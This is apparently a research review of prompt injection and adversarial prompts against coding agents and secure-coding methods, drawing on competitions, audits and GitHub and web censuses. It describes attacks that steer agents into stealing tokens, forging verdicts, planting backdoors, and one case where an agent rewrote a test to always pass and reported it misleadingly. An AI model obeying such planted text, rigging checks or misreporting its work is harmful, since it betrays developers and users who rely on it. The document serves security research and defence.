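Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code either. In 18 sessions, an agent's reasoning described the file as an attack. In three of these sessions, the agent failed to produce a secure solution to a task it had solved securely without the file, and in two it produced a secure solution only with the file. In one session, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file but still wrote vulnerable code. Because these were single runs, it might have made the same mistake without the file.

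### What the 2026 competition measured

Three researchers wrote the malicious instruction files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort, a three-week public competition on indirect prompt injection with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. The participants made 271,588 attempts to mislead agents running 13 models, all from 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

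Each participant controlled a piece of text, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a file, that the agent would read during an ordinary task. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action without revealing it in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those its message didn't meet the conditions for concealment.

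Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. Attacks on them succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents that used tools such as email and 3.13% for agents that operated a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from records of real coding sessions, were closer to what the models had seen in safety training.

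In the coding scenarios, an automatic check looked for a certain command or a change to certain files. Nobody tested the code for weaknesses, so the 2.51% doesn't measure how often attackers got vulnerable code. In one scenario that came close, an agent was helping with an open-source database project, and a participant hid in the documentation a false claim that a test was unreliable. The agent rewrote the test so that it would always pass, and told the user that this made the tests more stable. Such a test could stop the developers from noticing a vulnerability, though it isn't one itself.

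One type of attack in the competition gave the agent a legitimate-sounding reason for the harmful action. In an example based on real attempts, the participant dictated defective code and, here too, assured the agent that another part of the system would fix it automatically. Attempts of this general type succeeded 3.5% of the time, which was about average, so giving a legitimate-sounding reason brought no advantage.

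It is hard to infer the danger to developers from these percentages. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. The organisers also had providers turn off additional safety filters. But the rate counts every attempt, including early experiments, and a real attacker can keep trying. About 12,000 attempts were made against Claude Opus 4.5 and 99.5% failed, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

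Successful texts also worked on other models, especially if they had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant one. The organisers reran 44 texts that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the texts that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses therefore has reason to develop the attack on the most resistant model available, even though this takes more attempts.

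### Running a command and writing a vulnerability

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that text hidden in an open-source library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program while checking that library for vulnerabilities. Such an attack immediately harms the person running the agent. Vulnerable code does harm only after someone publishes the program and an attacker finds the flaw, and the victims may never have used an agent.

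An attack's success at making an agent run a harmful command is weak evidence that it can make the agent write vulnerable code, and vice versa. An agent can treat every unfamiliar command as suspicious, and its maker can require a human to approve the command first. Code that lacks a security check looks like ordinary code, so there is no single moment at which to stop the agent and ask for approval. But agents also write a great deal of code that people review and test before release, whereas a command takes effect as soon as it runs.

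An attacker who can get an agent to run commands may not need vulnerable code. Nor may the author of a malicious plug-in, who can steal passwords directly. Planting a vulnerability makes more sense for an attacker who wants to reach the program's eventual users, or who expects the developer's machine to block unfamiliar programs.

### A test that would settle the question

To find out whether attackers can still do what INSEC did, a tester would have to combine parts of these studies. The developer's request should stay ordinary, and the attacker should control only text that a stranger could plant, such as a comment, an instruction file or a code example. The attacker should adapt this text to each current agent, using tasks that aren't in the final test. The tester would run the resulting programs and try to exploit them, as Sun and colleagues did, because planted text that merely breaks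 the code doesn't help the attacker.

Each agent would have to do every task several times, with and without the planted text. Detecting a rise in the vulnerability rate from 20% to 30% takes roughly 300 programs written with the text and 300 without it, or about three runs each way of the 96 web tasks that Sun and colleagues used. The tester should also try harmless text of the same length, because any extra instructions might change an agent's code a little. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan a control of this kind.

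The attacker's budget matters more than it did in 2024, because an agent may work for minutes on a task that a completion model answered with one line. If a run costs 50 cents, a single round of INSEC's search costs $1,280. The attacker could save money by searching on a cheaper model and hoping that the text also works on the target model, as INSEC's comments partly did. A useful test would therefore measure the vulnerability rate at several budgets, perhaps $10, $1,000 and $100,000.

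If $10 still buys a rise of 50 points, anyone can mount the attack, and its rarity today would be little reason to discount it. If $100,000 buys only a few points, planted text would add less risk than the insecure code that many projects already contain. Between these cases, the risk would depend on how many attackers have enough money and a target worth spending it on.

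## Whether secure-coding methods hold up under adversarial prompts

Providers can't keep every hostile comment away from a model, but they may be able to train it to write secure code anyway. In January 2026, Tessa and colleagues audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, three methods meant to make models write safer code. Their data show that altering the comments around the code made SVEN and SafeCoder somewhat less secure. They reported that the share of programs that were both secure and working fell to between 3% and 17% under attack, but most of that fall comes from a stricter way of counting.

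### Training a model to prefer the secure version

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) describes SVEN, a method that steers a code model without changing the model. A language model turns each token it reads into a set of numbers that influence every token it writes later. SVEN adds extra sets of numbers, called a prefix, before the developer's prompt. These don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts them directly until the model writes more secure code. The prefix is about 0.1% of the size of the model.

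The training data were 803 pairs of programs, each showing real code before and after someone fixed a security flaw. He and Vechev marked only the code that the fix changed, such as the lines where it replaced a pasted database query with placeholders. They trained two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. In the marked parts, each prefix learned to make its own version of the code more likely than the other prefix did. Everywhere else, the training kept the model's predictions close to the original ones so that it would still write working programs.

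On 18 test tasks, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs written by the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. An ordinary comment stating that the code was secure had no such effect. The secure prefix also helped with some weaknesses that weren't in the training data, raising the share from 53.4% to 77.1% on one set of four weaknesses, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another set of 13.

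SafeCoder changes the model's own weights. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, combined SVEN's pairs with 465 new ones and added them to the usual training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In one pair, the secure program creates an encryption key of 2,048 bits and the insecure one a key of 1,024 bits. The training minimises two losses:

$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(\text{secure token}_t) \qquad L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t \log\big(1-P(\text{insecure token}_t)\big)$$

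Here m is 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the rest, and P is the probability the model gives the token. If the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.7, the second loss is about 1.2. If the probability falls to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.1. The first loss falls as the probability of "2048" rises.

After training with SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B wrote secure programs 91.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% after ordinary instruction training. The model's score on a standard set of programming exercises hardly changed (35.9% with SafeCoder, 36.8% without). But on weaknesses missing from the training data, its code was secure 50.4% of the time with SafeCoder and 49.3% without. The model seems to have learned fixes for particular weaknesses and little about secure coding in general.

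Both teams discarded programs that would not compile or parse and checked the rest with CodeQL, so their figures cover only valid programs. He and colleagues had also used CodeQL to select their 465 new training pairs, so SafeCoder may have learned to pass CodeQL's checks in particular.

### Repairing the code and rewriting the prompt

*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to repair insecure code that works with a commercial model the user can't retrain. The model writes a program from the user's prompt, and a static analyser counts the program's weaknesses. If there are none, the process stops. Otherwise, PromSec converts the program into a graph, for instance of the paths it can take when it runs. A second neural network alters the graph to remove weaknesses, and PromSec turns the result back into code. It then asks the language model what prompt would have produced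 the repaired code, and uses that prompt to start the next round. In tests, the process could run for up to 20 rounds and took about 14 queries and 71 seconds on average.

The aim is to find a prompt that minimises

$$\alpha\,k(c) + \beta\,d(c,c_0)$$

where k is the number of weaknesses in the new program c, d is how much its function differs from that of the original program c₀, and α and β set the importance of each. In training, PromSec estimates d from the similarity of the two graphs, without running either program. Deleting a flagged line could thus lower k while changing the graph only slightly, even if the program needed that line.

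Nazzal and colleagues ran 20 programs on random inputs before and after repair, and the outputs matched for all 20. But they had designed these programs for this test, with clear inputs and outputs, so the result may not hold for messier code.

### Altered comments on the original tests

In the first phase of the audit, Tessa and colleagues kept each method's own test and measure, and had GPT-4o alter the comments. In the harshest alteration, GPT-4o first added comments about avoiding a weakness, then replaced them with their opposites, so advice to validate input became advice to disable validation. Others reworded the request as a student's question or removed all but one comment.

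Inverted advice lowered SVEN's security rate on CodeGen from 93.7% to about 80.6%, and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 80.6%. The student's question lowered SVEN's rate by 9 percentage points and SafeCoder's by 2.7. Sparse context, with the comments reduced to one short question, lowered each method's rate by only between 2 and 3 points.

Even with inverted advice, both models did better than they had on ordinary prompts without SVEN or SafeCoder (59.1% and 66.6%). Tessa and colleagues didn't give the altered comments to the untreated models, so we can't tell how much of the benefit remained. If the untreated CodeGen also lost 13 points, SVEN's advantage would be as large as before.

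With SVEN's vulnerable prefix, comments with inverted advice raised the share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the model had simply followed the comments, the share should have fallen. The comments may have weakened the effect of both prefixes, perhaps because they were unlike SVEN's training data. Harmless comments of the same length would have been a useful control here too.

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev had already tested SVEN, their secure-coding method, on 16 small changes to one prompt, including misspellings and a nearby function that ran database commands insecurely. SVEN wrote secure code every time. But that prompt concerned SQL injection, which accounts for a quarter of SVEN's training and validation programs, more than any other weakness. None of the changes told the model to leave out a protection.

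A determined attacker could probably elicit more vulnerable code than the audit did, because GPT-4o wrote the audit's comments without seeing how the models responded. INSEC, by contrast, kept the comments that produced the most vulnerable code.

PromSec's score rose under every alteration, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. The highest score came after GPT-4o added 200 lines of unused functions. Tessa and colleagues suggest that scores rose because difficult inputs led to more rounds of repair. They are rightly suspicious of the result, because the static analyser Bandit both determines when PromSec stops and provides its score.

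One of the supposed attacks may even have helped. In it, Tessa and colleagues told GPT-4o to identify every vulnerability as a security expert would, with its type and an example of how to exploit it. They describe this as adding hints about insecure practices, but it is close to a security review, and PromSec's score rose from 88% to 94%. They also conclude that adding dead code, meaning code that never runs, significantly reduces security, but they tested this only on PromSec, and it raised PromSec's score every time.

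### How broken code passes as secure

In the second phase, Tessa and colleagues used CodeSecEval, a benchmark of Python tasks whose tests run each program to check both its function and its security. Without any attack, CodeQL passed 66.3% of SVEN's expected programs, 64.8% of SafeCoder's and 98.5% of PromSec's. Only 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, respectively, passed the benchmark's own tests.

A static analyser doesn't run the code, so it may find nothing wrong with a program that crashes before it reaches the database. In one task, PromSec's program had to read data from a web request, but it treated the request as the wrong type of object and crashed. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the program secure.

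Another PromSec program created an encryption key correctly but didn't put the code inside the function that the task required, so it failed the tests. A developer could fix this in seconds. The label "non-functional" therefore covers nearly finished programs as well as useless ones.

CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60.0% of all its programs didn't work. Even if none of the flagged programs worked, at least 59% of the programs that CodeQL passed didn't work either. The same calculation gives at least 50% for SVEN and 44% for SafeCoder. CodeQL's results alone would therefore badly mislead a buyer about how much usable code these methods produce.

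Tessa and colleagues go too far when they say that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. They divide the share of programs that CodeQL passed by the share that were both secure and working. Most of that ratio could come from broken programs, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed in working ones.

The results also don't show that the three methods caused the broken code, because Tessa and colleagues didn't run the untreated models on CodeSecEval. The underlying models were already weak at programming. Even the largest CodeGen model in He and Vechev's tests solved only 18.6% of a standard set of exercises on its first try, and 16.9% with SVEN. A model that fails most ordinary exercises won't write many programs that are both secure and working.

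Some of the tests may also be unfair. One task asks for a function that reads a login token using pickle, a Python format that can run hidden commands when a program opens it. The test then supplies a token in JSON instead, so a program can pass only by ignoring part of what the developer asked for.

### Whether the rates collapse under attack

In the third phase, Tessa and colleagues repeated the CodeSecEval tests with inverted advice and with student-style questions. The table shows the outcomes per 100 expected programs. The last column is meant to be the share that CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests all accepted, and it is the basis for their claim that true security rates "collapse to 3 to 17%".

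| Method and comments | No program | Didn't work | Ran but failed a test | Passed the tests | Reported agreed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, unaltered | 20.6 | 46.0 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| SVEN, inverted advice | 37.0 | 38.4 | 23.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| SVEN, student's question | 44.5 | 32.1 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| SafeCoder, unaltered | 26.6 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| SafeCoder, inverted advice | 22.2 | 41.2 | 33.7 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
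| SafeCoder, student's question | 54.3 | 18.7 | 25.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| PromSec, unaltered | 0 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| PromSec, inverted advice | 0 | 70.8 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 17.6 |
| PromSec, student's question | 0 | 76.0 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 15.2 |

The agreed rates were already between 7.0% and 15.5% before anyone altered a comment. With inverted advice, they rose for SVEN and PromSec and fell by less than one percentage point for SafeCoder. Most of the apparent collapse therefore comes from comparing scores of around 90% on the original tests with scores of around 10% on a much stricter test. The student's question more than halved the agreed rates for SVEN and SafeCoder but hardly affected PromSec's.

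The agreed rates are also wrong. If a program must pass the benchmark's tests and satisfy three other judges, the agreed rate can't be higher than the share that passed the tests, but it is higher in all nine rows. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it is within 0.1 points of the share that GPT-4o accepted. The calculation most likely left out the tests, so the column to the left of the agreed rates is more trustworthy.

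That column does show a fall under attack. With inverted advice, the share that passed dropped from 5.8% to 1.3% for SVEN and from 13.3% to 3.1% for PromSec, but only from 3.0% to 2.8% for SafeCoder. These percentages represent few programs. SVEN went from about 39 passing programs to 9, out of 670. Each of the 67 tasks was attempted ten times, so three tasks going from ten passes to none would be enough to explain SVEN's drop. Tessa and colleagues ran SVEN and SafeCoder only once, because a fixed random seed always gives the same programs. A different seed would have given different programs, and He and Vechev had used ten seeds.

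The attack also doesn't seem to have produced more working programs with vulnerabilities. The share that ran but failed a test never rose by more than 0.3 percentage points. These failures include both security problems and ordinary bugs, so security problems could have made up more of them, but CodeQL's results support the same conclusion. The share of expected programs that CodeQL flagged fell in all six comparisons, including from 13.1% to 1.9% for SVEN with inverted advice. Among the programs that the models produced, the flagged share rose in only one case, from about 12% to 18% for SafeCoder with the student's question.

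The increase was mostly in missing or broken programs, which are of little use to an attacker who wants a developer to publish a vulnerable shop. These results are weaker evidence that altered comments help attackers plant vulnerabilities than that they make the methods less useful.

The altered prompts may have broken the code by leaving out information. In the login task, the original description names the field that holds the token, but the examples with altered comments omit that description. SafeCoder's code looked for the token under an invented name when the prompt contained the inverted advice, and SVEN's code looked in the wrong field after the student's question. A human programmer could easily have made the same mistake. Tessa and colleagues say they kept the task fixed, but in this example they removed part of it. A fairer test would keep the full description and add the attacker's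 comment to it.

The student's question is also weak evidence of how real beginners' questions affect a model. Tessa and colleagues told GPT-4o to write a natural request, in a student's voice, that could plausibly lead a model to write a particular vulnerability. Real beginners may sometimes make such requests, but most aren't trying to elicit insecure code. A tester could learn how informal wording affects security by comparing actual students' questions with more formal versions of the same requests.

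All these results come from old models. The audit used CodeGen and CodeLlama-7B, and PromSec ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A current model would probably write far fewer broken programs, which would make it easier to see whether an attack causes vulnerabilities. But SVEN and SafeCoder need access to a model's internals, so only the provider could test them on most commercial models. Tessa and colleagues also left out some newer methods, including HexaCoder and SecCoder, because those methods lacked reproducible code or were close variations on these three.

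### When obeying is a security failure

If a model leaves out input validation because it was instructed to, whether it has failed depends on who wrote the instruction. A developer might know that another part of the program already validates the input, or might need a version without validation to test how the program handles bad data. If the model refused, the developer would have to write the code by hand, so the best response would probably be to follow the instruction and mention the risk. But if a malicious plug-in added the instruction, the model has failed, because the developer never asked for the flaw and may not notice it.

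He and Vechev seem to have thought that a prompt that leads directly to unsafe code is a poor test, and they dropped one task from their evaluation for this reason. In that task, the program reserved memory and a comment then called for writing to it, with no step in between to check that the memory was available. Every model wrote the unsafe version. Tessa and colleagues count similar behaviour as a failure, on the grounds that providers offer secure-coding methods as a guarantee of security.

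Both positions make sense because they concern different promises. A provider that promises secure code by default can still obey a developer who asks for insecure code, but one that promises secure code whatever the prompt contains cannot. Few developers would want the second promise kept strictly. The lecturer couldn't get a vulnerable example for a class, and the login task couldn't be completed as written, since its description specifies pickle even without an attack.

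An agent can sometimes tell who gave an instruction, because the developer's request arrives separately from text such as a stranger's bug report. The agent could then obey the request and treat the report only as information. A code-completion model has less information about who wrote what. A comment inserted by a malicious plug-in looks like part of the developer's own file, as does a comment that a colleague wrote years ago.

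When a model can't tell who wrote the comment, it has good reason to keep the check, at least if the check adds little overhead and doesn't stop the program from working. A developer who wanted the check removed can usually delete it in a few seconds, but if the model removes a check that the program needed, the developer may not notice, and customers may lose their data.

A useful evaluation would report how often the model leaves out a security check when the developer clearly asks it to, and how often it does so when the request appears only in a stranger's text. A good model would do this often in the first case and rarely in the second. The audit's single security rate can't distinguish such a model from one that obeys everybody. The rate would also be higher for a model that ignores the developer, since that model would keep every check.

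## How often adversarial prompts occur, and whether they will stay rare

A model's obedience to instructions planted by strangers matters more when such instructions are common. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published a census of instructions hidden from human readers on GitHub. They found 43 attacks on other people's AI agents in 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. At most five of the 43 asked for insecure code. Attacks are much more common in some other places, and nobody has counted them for long enough to tell whether they are spreading.

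### Searching 142.7 million items

Nakibly and Babo crawled all 95.1 million public issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes) created on GitHub from June to September 2026. They took another 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity, which let them go back to August 2025 and include comments.

The researchers first searched for typical attack phrases. In one month of data, a list of 3,721 phrases produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, such as discussions of prompt injection or tests of software that detects it. They then looked for any text that GitHub hides from readers but passes on to agents, regardless of its content, and narrowed the results in stages.

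| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| A small, fast model suspects instructions to an agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| Hidden text doesn't come only from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm that it addresses an AI agent | 2,281 |

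The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. GitHub copies a project's bug report template, including any hidden notes, into each new report, so it can look as if the person filing the report hid text that the project wrote.

Most of the 2,281 findings are harmless. In 1,519 of them, projects coordinate their own agents, for example with a hidden note in which one agent claims a task so that others leave it alone. Another 374 steer what an agent writes, for instance by asking an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese, and 345 restrict what agents may do. The remaining 43, or 2%, are attacks.

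The rate of all hidden text for agents more than doubled during the crawl, from 7.0 per million new items in June to 15.4 in September. Nearly all of the increase came from projects' messages to their own agents, which rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. The crawl found 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. One account posted 11 of the June attacks on a single day. Without those, the monthly counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4, while the number of new items on GitHub grew by 55%.

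With only 43 attacks, the overall rate is also uncertain. If attacks occurred independently at a steady rate, a 95% Poisson interval would put the true rate between about one in 2.5 million and one in 4.6 million. But attacks come in clusters, so the uncertainty is larger. If we count attacks with the same goal in the same project on the same day as one episode, and the 11 from June as a single episode too, there were 28 episodes, or about one per 5 million items.

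### What the attackers wanted

Nineteen of the 43 attacks were attempts to steal secrets, such as the access token that lets an agent change a project. Eight were attempts to forge an agent's verdict, for instance with a fake note that a bug report had already passed screening. The other 16 were attempts to make an agent do something else for the attacker's benefit. Eleven of these were the June cluster, in which the account's owner told any agent working on the issue to follow the account and give its projects stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

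Nakibly and Babo describe only one request for a backdoor. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players suggested. One player asked for a command that would also secretly award them a million points, and told the agent to hide this from reviewers. The paper doesn't describe the remaining four attacks in this group individually. Even if all four also sought insecure code, the total would be five, or about one in 29 million items. If the game bot was the only case, the estimate is one in 143 million, and a single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 26 million to one in several billion.

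The game bot request also differs from most laboratory attacks. It was an open request for an extra function, whereas INSEC, a malicious plug-in by Jenko and colleagues, makes a model write an insecure version of code that the developer wanted anyway. A forged approval could also let insecure code into a project, but the attacker would have to write that code.

Some of the 43 may have come from security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targeted projects that pay for vulnerability reports. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets. Leaving them out would lower the rate to about one in 3.9 million.

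### Replaying the attacks

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five current models in the role of the targeted agent. The models could make tool calls to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but none of the calls took effect. Each model responded once to each attack.

| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
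|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out 19% of the attacks, one of them only in part. It followed four of the eight that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Seven of these eight failures came when it played an agent that sorts new bug reports. Projects have good reason to use a cheap model for that job, since the agent has to read every report.

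The zeros don't rule out a low success rate for these attacks, since a model that follows 5% of them would still have an 11% chance of following none of the 43. Claude Opus 5.5 also avoided many attacks by giving no answer, which left the legitimate task undone. It gave no answer on six of the items even after the researchers had removed the hidden comments.

No model carried out an attack once the hidden comments were removed. This was almost certain, because the comments contained the attackers' instructions. The result supports filtering out hidden comments as a defence against attacks that use them, but an attacker could get past the filter by putting the instructions in visible text. The filter would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when it comes from outsiders.

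None of the five models followed the request for a backdoor, but the test could hardly have detected a willingness to do so. The researchers judged only each agent's first response, which an agent would normally use to read the game bot's code before adding a command. To find out whether planted text leads to insecure code, a tester would have to let the agent finish the task.

### What the census leaves out

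Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text in public places. They left out private repositories, commit messages, program code, the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, and anything an attacker wrote openly in a bug report. An editor plug-in like INSEC's would leave nothing on GitHub for them to count.

The census is therefore least complete for the methods best suited to producing insecure code. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy insecure code from elsewhere in a project, so an attacker could plant such code instead of a hidden instruction, and the census would miss it. It would also miss a visible bug report that recommended an insecure fix.

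The search probably also missed some hidden attacks. Human reviewers corrected the stronger model's labels for 11 of the 43, which it had classed as mere attempts to steer an agent's writing. But the reviewers never saw the items that the models had discarded, so nobody knows how many attacks were among them. Coverage of comments was also incomplete, because GH Archive covers only part of GitHub. In August 2026 it held roughly 2% as many issues as the full crawl.

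The researchers also searched the README files of the two million projects with the most stars. Four contained attacks, but two were copies of the others. Another 250,000 READMEs from new projects contained none.

### Hidden instructions on the wider web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They used 3,963 search phrases, then checked the matches individually or in groups of similar cases. They would have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording and many in languages other than English.

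The 8 per million is a better figure for how many ordinary web pages contain an instruction than the rate Nakibly and Babo give, which is roughly 13 per million and close to their 16 per million for all hidden text on GitHub. They calculate the web rate by dividing all 15,387 instructions in the study by the 1.2 billion addresses. But some pages contain several instructions, and more than 3,000 of the total came from separate searches aimed at finding them.

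Most of these pages have nothing to do with attacks on programmers. About 81% of the instructions in the main sample came from the people who run the sites, many of whom want to stop AI companies from collecting their content. The most common instruction across all the searches tells a model to produce random numbers. Others forbid copying, are meant to expose automated visitors, or ask for a favourable review. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract data, and the researchers did not identify vulnerable code as an objective.

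Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions. Small models followed the hidden instruction instead of the request in 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for the page's underlying code, which often reveals that text is hidden. Part of that drop occurred because the code was too long for some models, and about a fifth of the runs with code ended in an error. The 8% rate also comes from summarising, so it is weak evidence of whether a web page can make an agent write a vulnerable program.

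In an April 2026 post, Google reported that malicious instructions in an archive of web pages had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, they would triple in a year. But Google doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentage, and it describes the attempts to steal data as few and mostly unsophisticated. Many of the people who wrote the instructions seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

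### The answer depends on what you count

Attacks are far more common among skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that people download to give an agent new abilities. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two online collections. They ran the suspicious ones in isolation, with fake passwords as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious. That is about one in 630, more than 5,000 times the rate of attacks in the GitHub census.

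The table compares these counts. The web rows include harmless instructions, while the other rows include only attacks.

| What the researchers counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 43 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| READMEs of popular GitHub projects | 4 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Web pages | 9,676 | 1 in 124,000 |
| Websites (hosts) | 285 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Agent skills | 157 | 1 in 630 |

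Even for skills, the rate depends on the collection. Liu and colleagues found that one in about 540 skills was malicious in one collection and one in 1,200 in the other. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that an automated search flagged none of the 2,512 skills on a third site, Skills.sh. At a rate of one in 630, we would expect about four malicious skills there.

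The rate also depends on what counts as malicious. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky without establishing intent. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) likewise separates skills meant to harm from those that merely give an agent too much power. Researchers must also decide whether to count copies. One attacker produced 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills on another site, ClawHub, but counts each republished copy separately. Counting copies shows how likely users are to encounter a malicious skill, but not how many attackers there are.

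An average over all of GitHub includes millions of abandoned hobby projects, so it can badly understate the risk to a particular project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks hit projects belonging to six large technology companies. In an extreme example, four were in the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the last of them in issue number 28,901. Even if we count every number the project had used by then, that is about one attack per 7,200 items, some 460 times the average for GitHub.

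A single planted text can also affect many agents. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Closing a bug report doesn't delete it, so an agent that searches old reports may still read the attack. The census counts such a report once, however many agents read it.

Plug-ins show most clearly why it matters whether frequency is measured across all requests or per developer. Suppose a million developers use a coding assistant and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, install INSEC's plug-in. If all developers send equally many requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none that the plug-in altered. But the plug-in adds its comment to every request from those 100 developers. A provider that reported only the average across all developers would make the attack look negligible to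 the people it affects most.

### What users ask for themselves

Users who want insecure code can ask for it, and researchers can count such requests in conversation logs. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Of 837,989 conversations, 82,843, or about one in ten, contain code that ChatGPT wrote. The researchers also observe that users rarely ask about the code's security.

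These logs are useful for studying ordinary requests but too small for very rare ones. If hostile requests were as rare as attacks on GitHub, the 82,843 conversations would have only about a 2.5% chance of containing one. A researcher who read them all and found none could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 28,000 is hostile. The logs also come from a chatbot, so they don't include what a plug-in adds to requests in a code editor.

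Collections of hostile prompts can show whether a model refuses requests for malicious code, but not how often real users send such requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen such collections, and several consist of prompts that language models wrote for testing.

The companies that run coding assistants could use their own logs to measure how often adversarial prompts occur. A company that publishes a threat report on the accounts it has banned would also need to state how many requests it examined, and to count people who want a vulnerable program separately from those who want a virus or help breaking into a computer. Even then, the company couldn't always tell a lecturer preparing an exercise from someone hiding a vulnerability in a software library.

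### Two incidents in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, an attacker got a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into a marketplace for code editors. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), it was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them. The extension tried to give the attacker a way to log in to users' computers and sent back the names of settings that looked like passwords or access keys.

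This attacker had much the same position as INSEC's malicious plug-in but used it to break into machines. If the extension had altered requests instead, and each of 5,000 developers had sent 50 requests in those 11 hours, a single upload would have produced 250,000 adversarial prompts, but a count of malicious extensions would have included it only once.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the other incident, in which a file on a customer's computer contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. The security firm Forever Security stopped the installation and then tested the file. Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. For Claude Code, the firm wrote a different file, designed to redirect the agent's traffic to a server the researchers controlled and reveal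 the user's login token. That worked about half the time.

Both rates are far higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's 19%, the highest overall rate of any model in the GitHub replay. The file was long and looked like dull engineering guidelines, and the firm found that Codex refused a short request to install the package. Codex is also designed to follow instruction files in folders it trusts, whereas a bug report comes from a stranger. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of the firm's customers sometimes run an agent in their Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking. The firm sells protection against such attacks and measured only its own customers, so the habit may be less common elsewhere.

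Neither attacker tried to make a model write vulnerable code. The closest published example is a demonstration in Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), which showed that an attacker could use a bug report to make GitHub Copilot's agent add a backdoor to a project.

### Why attackers may not bother

Both October attackers directly targeted the developer's machine or accounts, which is usually quicker than planting a vulnerability. Malicious skills follow a similar pattern. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 86% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting the task. The paper describes most of the sample as ordinary malware adapted to reach victims in a new way.

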